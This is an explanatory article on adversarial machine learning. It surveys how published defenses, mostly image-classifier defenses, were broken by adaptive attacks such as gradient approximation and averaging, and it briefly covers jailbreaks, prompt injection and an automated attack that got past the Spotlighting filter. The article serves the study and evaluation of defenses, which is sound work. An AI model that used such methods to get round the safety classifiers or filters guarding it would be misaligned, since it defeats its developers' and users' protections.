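# Published machine-learning defenses that were later broken, and when they still advance AI safety

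## What is a defense, and what does it mean to break one?

In machine learning, a defense is a method meant to stop an attacker from making a system fail in a specified way. Researchers have published defenses for image-recognition programs, chatbots, and schemes that label AI-generated content, and other researchers have since defeated most of the ones they seriously attacked. The study of both attacks and defenses is called adversarial machine learning, and it is older than today's neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US standards agency NIST, traces early attacks to a 1988 paper and to 2004 work on spam filters.

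In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies photographs, labeled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (KDnuggets, *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks*, 2019). No pixel value changed by more than 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees the same panda in both pictures. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such inputs to "optical illusions for machines".

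An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given a picture $x$ with true label $y$, a classifier $f$, a distance measure $D$ and a small limit $\epsilon$, the attacker looks for a picture $x'$ such that $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and $f(x') \ne y$. A common choice for $D$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

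Finding the panda's pattern took one calculation. The gradient of the network's error shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value makes the error grow, and the attacker moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that does. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that many small changes add up to a large one. A color picture 224 pixels square holds 150,528 numbers. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight of size 0.01 and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every number by 0.007, too little to see, in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5, which can easily be enough to change the answer.

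### Three families of defense

Defenses of image classifiers came first. Some train the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, some clean the image before the network processes it, and some try to detect tampering. The problem is artificial because few real attackers limit themselves to invisible changes. But it is easy to state, and defenses are easy to score because the network's label is either right or wrong.

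*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two threats to language models. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's safeguards, typically to obtain harmful information. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. Developers respond with carefully worded standing instructions, further training, and safety classifiers, which are separate models or probes that screen inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. No limit like $\epsilon$ applies to these attacks, so the attacker may write anything, and somebody has to judge whether the reply was harmful.

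A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text, images or sound that the holder of a key can detect. An attacker wants to remove the signal so that machine-made content passes for human work, or to add it to something a person made. A successful attack doesn't affect how the model works, but it undermines the evidence of where the content came from. The attacker is again somewhat limited in how much they can change the content, because removing the signal gains them little if it also ruins the picture.

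### Who is the attacker?

A defense's claim always concerns some attacker, and the threat model is the statement of what that attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, an attacker of an image classifier might want any wrong label, know the network completely, and be able to change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Carlini and colleagues insist on a stated threat model because, without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim or any experiment could. A break is an attack within the stated threat model that shows the claim to be false. If the claim covers changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, an attack that succeeds under a different measure may be valuable research, but it does not break the defense.

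Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. A white-box attacker has the model's design and parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be a set of probabilities or just the final answer. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box. Security researchers conventionally assume that attackers will learn how a defense works, a principle that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, provided that it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

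Knowing the defense matters most when the attacker uses that knowledge to design the attack. A static attack set is a fixed collection of old attacks that researchers reuse to test new defenses. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fixed, with knowledge of how it works. The adaptive attacker doesn't need to see inside the model. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker gets ten rounds of black-box queries to refine a malicious web page. The non-adaptive attacker knows nothing about the defense and uses one default pop-up and landing page per case.

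The two kinds of test can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues examined Spotlighting, a defense against prompt injection that uses special markers to help a model tell trusted text from the rest. Static attacks from a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1%, which showed only that Spotlighting resisted those particular attacks. An automated search that kept revising its attacks against the defended model succeeded more than 95% of the time.

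### Counting successes

Both of those figures are attack success rates, a term that can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of target tasks on which an attack succeeds. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a common version for language models: take $n$ forbidden requests, allow up to $K$ tries at each, and count the attack as successful on a request if any try succeeds. If each try works independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. Two papers can correctly report 1% and 60% for the same attack on the same model if one measures success per try and the other measures success per request over 90 tries.

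Evaluators must also decide what counts as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues translated forbidden requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three models. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the replies were. The team read one set of 50 replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both do so accurately. They liken the usual practice to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

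A system can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing every request. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a defense that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behavior, and calls it impractical. According to the survey, most published evaluations of agents don't report how often legitimate behavior is flagged.

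Machine-learning researchers usually report average performance, such as 95% for a classifier that gets 95 of 100 test pictures right. But an attacker chooses inputs to cause errors. If the shifts of 0.007 in the model with 150,528 inputs go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.03, compared with 10.5 when the attacker chooses the directions. Testing with random noise would therefore make the model look very sturdy. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while an attacker who knows what to look for may find it directly.

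Security therefore judges the worst case. Where ordinary evaluation averages the loss $L(f(x), y)$, a measure of how wrong the answer is, the adversarial version is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

This still averages over pictures, but for each picture it takes the most damaging change the threat model permits. For a large network, the maximum damage is usually too hard to compute exactly, so evaluators estimate it with the best attack they have. A weak attack underestimates it and makes the defense look stronger than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack is enough to refute a defense, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

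### Three outcomes that share one word

"Broken" can refer to at least three different events, which a hypothetical example helps distinguish. Suppose attackers can get a chatbot to answer 90 of 100 forbidden requests. A developer adds a filter, replays a fixed set of attacks, sees 2 succeed, and publishes an attack success rate of 2%.

The filter may have given no real protection. If an adaptive attacker can change the wording and bring the attack success rate back to 90%, the published 2% measured only how well the old attacks worked against the new system. Gradient masking causes the same problem in image classifiers. It makes a model hard to attack with gradient methods without making it robust, because the adversarial examples still exist and only the usual way of finding them fails.

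The filter may also have helped, but less than its developer claimed. Suppose the adaptive attacker gets 40 of the 100 requests through. The claimed rate of 2% was too low by a factor of twenty, but 50 requests that used to succeed now fail. This filter is a partial defense, one that stops some attackers or makes their attacks harder but does not stop the strongest attackers.

In the remaining case, a more careful developer claims only that an attacker with 1,000 queries will succeed on at most 5 requests. Independent testers try this and succeed on 4. Then a well-funded team succeeds on 85, using 100,000 queries over three weeks. This attack is outside the threat model, so the claim still holds and, strictly speaking, the defense has not been broken. But the filter does not adequately protect a company that bought it to keep out well-funded teams.

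A single success rate is often not enough to distinguish a worthless defense from one that makes attacks much harder. Nasr and colleagues grant their attackers large computing resources and state that they are studying only whether each defense is effective, not how hard it is to break. That is the right design for testing a claim of robustness. But with those resources, one would expect a success rate above 90% against either a worthless filter or one that made the attack require fifty times the resources. Distinguishing the two requires running comparable attacks on the undefended system and recording the resources used with and without the defense.

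### What the dispute is about

Researchers disagree more about what a partial defense is worth than about whether defenses get broken. Supporters of partial defenses argue that attackers have limited resources. Vassilev and colleagues accept theoretical results showing that if a model has any probability of misbehaving, some prompts will trigger the misbehavior. But they argue that adversarial testing before release can close off many routes of attack and make the rest require more resources than would-be attackers are willing or able to commit. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), which derives an impossibility result for one class of protective wrappers around language models, warns against reading it as proof that defense is futile. Even Nasr and colleagues, who beat every filter they tried, acknowledge that filters block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Supporters also argue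 that researchers learn from failed defenses.

The critics reply that researchers have been slow to learn the lesson. Nasr and colleagues write that success on static tests "provides only a false sense of security". They are concerned about false assurance, which is more confidence in a defense than its protection justifies, because it changes what people do. A firm that believes its filter works may connect its chatbot to its customers' email. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, concede that newer language models may be harder to attack on average, but they see barely any improvement in the worst case and caution that another decade of work may yield no meaningful progress. They add that piling up safeguards and keeping the details secret makes a system harder for outsiders to test, so it can seem safe while being less well understood.

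The value of an imperfect defense depends largely on how much harm one successful attack can do. If 10,000 people try to misuse a system and a filter stops 99% of them, 100 get through. That is excellent for a spam filter, but if the filter is meant to block instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, it may be close to useless, unless the 9,900 people it stopped included everyone capable of acting on the instructions. It also matters whether the people relying on the filter have heard the 99% figure or only that the system is protected.

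A defense that was later broken might still have done some good. It may, for example, leave lasting knowledge, such as an explanation of why models fail that remains true after the defense is broken. Rando and colleagues consider scientific understanding a legitimate reason for this research in itself, provided that authors state that this is their goal. A broken defense may also lead to better tests. Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist for evaluators in which each item would have exposed a flaw in several earlier defenses, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes the public leaderboards that researchers set up after a series of faulty evaluations.

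A broken defense may also have increased the time, money, skill and risk attackers needed to succeed. That can be worthwhile as long as some attackers give up, even if the best never do. Lastly, it may have delayed harm until a better defense existed. If a filter holds for eight months while its replacement takes six to build, the replacement is ready before the filter fails. If nobody is building a replacement, the filter only delays the harm.

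## How often were defenses of image classifiers broken, and why?

Image classifiers have the longest record of published defenses and serious attacks on those defenses. The studies described here, published between 2016 and 2024, tested about 35 defenses, and only two held up as claimed. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. An undefended network typically scores near zero. Most of the tests used MNIST (small gray images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (color photographs 32 pixels square, in ten categories) or ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories).

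### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reasoned that attackers rely on gradients, so a network whose output barely reacts to small changes should be hard to attack. The last step of a classifier, called the softmax, turns raw scores $z_i$, known as logits, into probabilities. Papernot and colleagues divided the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature:

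$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Defensive distillation trains one network at a high temperature $T$, uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size at the same temperature, and sets $T$ back to 1 when the second network is used. It reduced the success rate of an existing attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It also shrank the gradients by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also stopped the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on the panda image.

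That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the gradients had vanished. A network trained with its logits divided by $T = 100$ learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, and these are no longer scaled down when $T$ returns to 1. If an ordinary network gives two labels logits of 5 and 1, the softmax turns them into probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8%. With logits of 500 and 100, the second probability is about $10^{-174}$, which is far too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores zero and the gradient becomes zero too. Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by the $T$ used in training before computing the gradient. With that and two smaller changes, their attack produced the attacker's chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

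A month later Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded on every picture, with or without distillation. The old attack's success rate had dropped from 91% to 0.5% as $T$ rose from 1 to 100, which seemed to show that higher temperatures made the network more robust. But with one of the new attacks, the size of the change needed to fool the network had no relation to temperature (a correlation of −0.05). Distillation did raise the average change needed, measured as Euclidean distance, from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and Wagner called this marginal. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the designers of distillation later extended it to deal with its numerical instabilities.

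### Ten detectors

Since nobody had managed to make networks label adversarial examples correctly, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose this. Six performed much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about the detector. The designers had mostly tested against weak attacks. One detector, based on the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

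Other detectors worked well until the attacker took them into account. One, a second neural network trained to tell normal images from adversarial ones, caught 98% of attacks on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra label, "adversarial", and ran their usual attack on it. The attack succeeded every time, with changes to the images about 10% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

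Another detector depended on a quirk of its test data. It checked pictures for unusual statistical components. This worked on MNIST because the border pixels around each digit are almost always exactly zero, and standard attacks changed them. On CIFAR-10, where pictures have no such border, attacked and normal pictures did not differ in this way.

The most resistant method switched off parts of the network at random and checked whether the answer stayed the same. The detector still caught 60% of adversarial examples from the first adaptive attack, and the defense would have been published as a success if testing had stopped there. Carlini and Wagner found that their formula guided the search poorly, so they rewrote it to fool many random versions of the network at once. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than before, though people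 still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner called this partial defense the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken".

### Gradient masking and the 2018 defenses

Athalye and colleagues studied the defenses that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted in 2018, excluding two with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. The other nine had all been tested against white-box attackers, but seven of them appeared strong because of gradient masking. Their attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the threat models the designers had chosen.

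A toy classifier with a single pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 shows how masking works. The defense rounds $x$ to the nearest tenth, giving $g(x)$, and the classifier computes the score $2g(x) - 1.1$. A negative score means "cat" and a positive score means "dog". At $x = 0.53$, the rounded value is 0.5 and the score is −0.1, which means "cat". The attacker may change $x$ by at most 0.031, roughly 8/255. The value 0.56 is an adversarial example within that limit, because it rounds to 0.6 and gives a score of 0.1, which means "dog".

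A gradient attack cannot find it. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score is 2 times the slope of the rounding step. That slope is zero at 0.53, since 0.529 and 0.531 both round to 0.5. The gradient is therefore $2 \times 0 = 0$, so the attack leaves $x$ unchanged. A designer who takes the attack's failure as evidence will report that the classifier is robust. With one pixel value, the attacker could try both directions, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which gives $2^{3072}$ combinations of "up" and "down", far too many to try.

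Athalye and colleagues got around this by noticing that rounding changes the picture very little, so $g(x) \approx x$. Their attack uses the real rounding step to compute the score, but replaces it with the identity function on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The identity function returns its input unchanged, so its slope is 1. The gradient is now $2 \times 1 = 2$, so the attacker raises $x$. A step of 0.015 takes $x$ to 0.545, which still rounds to 0.5. A second step takes it to 0.56, and the answer changes to "dog". Because the substitute gradient is approximate, an attack may need more steps than usual.

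They used this trick, which they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, on defenses that cleaned up pictures by reducing the number of color levels, compressing them as JPEG files or rebuilding them from patches. The designers had reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet for the strongest versions, and the attack reduced it to 0%. A similar trick worked on thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, in which the network learns from correctly labeled adversarial examples, thermometer encoding had a claimed accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. The attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

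Random defenses mask gradients in another way. If the defense resizes or shifts the picture at random each time, a gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. The attacker can average. For a random transformation $t$,

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big],$$

so the mean of many sampled gradients approximates the gradient of the classifier's average behavior. Suppose the true gradient for some pixel value is 1 and the random choices add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single sample has the right sign about 58% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The average of 100 samples has a noise level of 0.5 and the right sign about 98% of the time.

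One of the 2018 defenses randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture. Its designers' best attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they called an attack over many more random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging gradients over the random choices, and accuracy fell to zero. Averaging ten gradients per step was enough to reduce accuracy to zero for another defense, which randomly switched off parts of the network.

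Masking can also come from very long computations. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both used a generative model, trained to produce realistic pictures, to replace the input with a similar but more natural-looking picture. The gradient fades or explodes as it passes back through hundreds of repeated operations. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, tested on MNIST, was only partly broken and kept 55% accuracy. The seventh method was a detector whose creators told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defense. It classified 97% of high-confidence adversarial examples as normal, and accuracy fell to 5%.

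The two defenses that held were versions of adversarial training, and their claims were modest. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and the other kept about 15% against image changes half as large.

### Thirteen more in 2020

After 2018, designers of defenses should have known about adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of defenses whose designers had tried one rose from near zero in the 2017 batch to a third in the 2018 batch and "nearly all" of the thirteen they examined. The abstract suggests that all thirteen had been tested this way, but the detailed accounts support ten or eleven at most, because two of the defense papers contained no adaptive test and a third had no explicit one. All thirteen defenses fell short of their claims. Figures in the table are robust accuracy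 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of about 8/255 unless noted otherwise.

| Defense | Designers' result | Result under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All (keeps only the strongest signals in each layer) | 50.0% with adversarial training | 0.16% |
| The Odds Are Odd (flags inputs whose scores shift under noise) | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifiers | Above 0% even for very large changes | 0% |
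| Sparse Fourier transform (compresses the picture) | Over 75% on MNIST with 55 pixels changed | Typical attack needs about 15 pixels, as with no defense |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy (new training formula) | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes (many classifiers, each with a different task) | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (several deliberately different classifiers) | 48.4% at a limit of 0.01 | 0% |
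| EMPIR (classifiers with different numerical precision) | 13.5% at a limit of 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Temporal dependency (detector for speech recognition) | Low attack success even with no limit | 100% attack success, with changes 12% larger than with no defense |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other pictures) | About 57% | 43.9%, against 42.5% without it |
| ME-Net (drops pixels at random and fills them in) | 50% with adversarial training | 32% |
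| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector per category) | 55% for the better version | 37% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (detector) | Standard attacks succeeded about 8% to 32% of the time | 0%, with no attacks detected |

Few of these breaks needed new techniques. The ensemble diversity method had looked robust mostly because its original evaluation stopped searching too early, running standard gradient attacks for only ten steps each. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy dropped from 48% to 26%. It fell further to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% when they also repeated the attack three times. A different kind of attack, repeated a few times, reduced accuracy to zero.

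Other designers tested their defense with an adaptive attack but gave the attack slightly the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers of asymmetrical adversarial training "seemed to have done everything right", and they expected the defense to hold. It has a separate detector for each category, and an attacker only needs to fool the detector for the category that the classifier names. The designers' attack tried to raise the detector scores for all the wrong categories at once, which wasted much of the small change allowed to the image. Targeting one wrong category at a time cut the accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of the better one from 55% to 37%.

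### Sabre and Ensemble Everything Everywhere

IEEE S&P 2024, a top computer security conference, accepted a defense called Sabre that filters the picture before classifying it. Its designers reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the previous best defense. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) found that some of Sabre's reported results could not have come from a correct test. Sabre supposedly kept 92.66% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn any picture plain gray. On a set of speech recordings, Sabre was also more accurate under attack (95.68%) than without one (83.57%).

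The cause was a misuse of the identity trick. Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, but the designers' test code replaced it with the identity's, which was much less useful. When Carlini removed the replacement by changing one line, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The designers then released three revised versions of the code. The first added a rounding step with a faulty gradient that pointed away from the adversarial examples. The second rounded values to eight levels, with a gradient of exactly zero as in the toy case above. It appeared to have 90% robust accuracy, but this fell to 0% when Carlini ignored the rounding during the attack. In the third, the standard attack made the classifier more accurate, so he reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%. The attack was less effective on MNIST, where the first revision turned every pixel fully black or white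 and the attack succeeded only 21% of the time. But researchers had known since 2017 that this kind of rounding helps on MNIST, and rounding alone had held attacks to a 13% success rate.

The other 2024 case is more favorable to the defenders. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Lakshminarayanan fed a network several noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions, took predictions from many of its layers and combined them with an unusual voting rule. As evidence for the defense, they reported that when they attacked the model, the changes to the picture often looked to a person like the target category, as one would hope if the network had learned to recognize pictures more as people do. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained the model with the official code and reproduced 62%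 robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 categories. They then tested the original attack by altering the model so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the attack found one only 60% of the time.

Their own attack took more steps, replaced the voting rule with a plain average while searching, and averaged over the randomness. It reduced accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The recognizable patterns were real but did not reliably indicate robustness.

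The first version of this attack ran in several stages and had a serious bug. Each stage measured the 8/255 limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so the total change could exceed the limit. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that changes had reached as much as 160/255, twenty times the limit, and argued that the defense keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attackers stay within that limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and published the figures given above. The defense's original claim was far too high, but 11% to 14% is still more than an undefended network achieves.

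### Why designers kept making the same mistake

When an attack finds no adversarial examples, the result looks the same whether the model is robust or the search is bad. In most experimental work, a bug makes a new method look worse, so the researcher looks for it. But a bug in a test of a defense usually makes the defense look better, so the researcher has less reason to look. Carlini adds that reviewers find bold claims tempting.

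Designers who denied gradient masking often cited evidence that can appear with or without it. Sabre's designers wrote that their system was "end-to-end differentiable", which means that a gradient exists, but that gradient can still be zero or point the wrong way. The designers of the error-correcting-code defense ruled out masking because accuracy fell steeply as they allowed larger changes. But their model still scored nearly 40% when changes of up to 0.5 were allowed, where it should have done no better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a chain of exponentials and logarithms that cancel mathematically but produce unstable gradients on a computer.

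People also meant different things by "adaptive". Sabre's designers told Carlini that they took an adaptive attack to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that designing one against Sabre itself was outside the paper's scope. They granted that adversarial examples must exist at a limit of 0.5 but replied that this "does not guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations", which is a claim about today's attack software. Many others tested their defenses with an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, changing it little. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that papers like their own were partly to blame, because they tended to present only the final, successful attack and leave out the failed attempts and the reasoning behind it. They also point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it.

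### How far the record generalizes

These studies don't give an overall failure rate for published defenses because none of them sampled the whole literature. The 2018 study comes closest because it covered every accepted defense of a defined type at one conference, and seven of the nine failed. The 2017 study examined the earliest detection papers. For the 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues picked papers from three leading conferences that each illustrated a different idea. They skipped papers they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen, and they reported every case they selected. Sabre and Ensemble Everything Everywhere each drew attention individually, so their failures show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

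If a fifth of all defenses were sound, thirteen picked at random would still all be unsound about 5.5% of the time ($0.8^{13}$). These thirteen weren't picked at random, and it isn't obvious which way the sample is biased. Attackers may favor targets that look easy, and failed attacks make dull papers that may never be published, but attackers also have reason to go after the strongest claims. Carlini is an author of all these attack studies, so the record shows how defenses fare against a few exceptionally skilled people. That is a fair test of a white-box claim but little evidence of how defenses fare against ordinary attackers. The evidence supports the conclusion that when these people published an attack on a defense backed only by experiments, apart from adversarial training, the defense's claims nearly always turned out to be false. This is narrower than the claim by Zhang and colleagues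 that such defenses "all end up broken without exception".

Faulty attacks probably don't explain much of this, because an adversarial example is easy to check. Anyone can measure the change and run the picture through the model. Tramèr and colleagues offered their examples to the designers of all thirteen defenses, and twelve teams confirmed the results. After their bug, Zhang and colleagues saved their pictures to disk and checked them with a separate program. A bigger concern is that the attackers may not always have tested the right model. Designers had not released code for seven of the ten detectors in 2017, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them, and they admit that one was very hard to train. Zhang and colleagues could not get the largest versions of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, for which the designers had claimed 72% on CIFAR-10.

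A defense may also contain a usable idea even if its claims are refuted. ME-Net's full system did much worse than reported, but its underlying classifier, trained only on pictures with missing and rebuilt pixels, kept at least 10% accuracy with no other protection. Tramèr and colleagues found that remarkable and stressed that they were judging how the defenses had been tested, not dismissing the techniques. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) returned to one of the thirteen ideas, worked out why earlier versions had been weak, and reported better robustness than ordinary ensembles under adaptive attack. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers had also tried adversarial training and wrongly dismissed it before others made it work.

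## What did the broken image defenses leave behind?

Adversarial training is older than defensive distillation. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014 in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", using their one-step attack to make the training examples. On MNIST, it cut the error rate on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### From one step to ten

A network can do well in this kind of training through gradient masking, without becoming robust. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded this in a CIFAR-10 network trained against one-step attacks. The network kept resisting the one-step attack, but its accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% during a single pass through the training data. Pan repeated the run, saving the network every 25 batches, and found that the collapse took only 75 batches.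 Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80% at about the same time, so anyone watching the usual training figures would have thought the run was going well. Even robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack was misleading, because it rose to 86%.

Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained against a stronger attack with many steps. Their objective was

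$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ is the change to the picture, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss that evaluators try to estimate. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on the worst pictures the attack can find.

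The search for those pictures, called projected gradient descent, repeats one update:

$$\delta^{t}=\mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),y\big)\Big).$$

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used the common settings of ten attack steps, a step size $\alpha$ of 2/255 and a limit $\epsilon$ of 8/255. If a pixel value starts with a random change of +3/255 and the gradient keeps pointing toward larger values, the change grows to 5/255, then 7/255, then 9/255, which clipping cuts back to 8/255. If the gradient then reverses, the next step reduces the change to 6/255. The attack computes a new gradient at every step, so a network that misdirects only the first gradient gains little. After ten steps, the trainer updates the weights once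 and starts a new search on the next batch.

There is no proof that ten steps find the true maximum, so the evidence for adversarial training is that stronger attacks have only slightly reduced the accuracy it preserves. Madry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the 2018 study, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, still lists it at 44.04% under a much more thorough set of attacks.

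The protection is narrow, though. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that training only against attacks that cap the largest pixel change gives limited robustness to attacks constrained by another measure of distance. The training also takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues found that a ten-step training iteration takes nine times as much as an ordinary one, which is why people still work on the one-step version. Pan's repair to that version keeps a running average of the weights and resets the network to it whenever robust accuracy drops on held-out pictures. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none did with it, and the resulting networks reached 50.45% robust accuracy.

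### Randomized smoothing

The other line of work began with PixelDP, a defense with a guarantee, which Lecuyer and colleagues introduced in 2018. It borrowed from differential privacy, a theory of how to add noise to statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person's record, and treated a picture's pixels as the records. The guarantee is that if the defender adds random noise before classifying, a small change to the picture can only slightly change the probability of each label.

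If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, moving the picture by a Euclidean distance of at most $R$ can raise a label's probability from $p$ to at most $e^{a}p+b$, where $R=\sigma a/\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/b)}$ and $a$ is at most 1. The most likely label, with probability $p_A$, is guaranteed to remain the most likely if $p_A>e^{2a}p_B+(1+e^{a})b$, where $p_B$ is the runner-up's probability. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the largest $R$ that meets this condition is about 0.19, at roughly $a=0.95$ and $b=0.064$.

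That bound is correct but loose, because the privacy theory was built for a more general problem. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact worst case. Their smoothed classifier returns whichever label the network gives most often to noisy copies of the picture, and that label cannot change within the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

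Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$. The same example now gives $R=0.25\times 2.56$, or about 0.64, more than three times the PixelDP radius.

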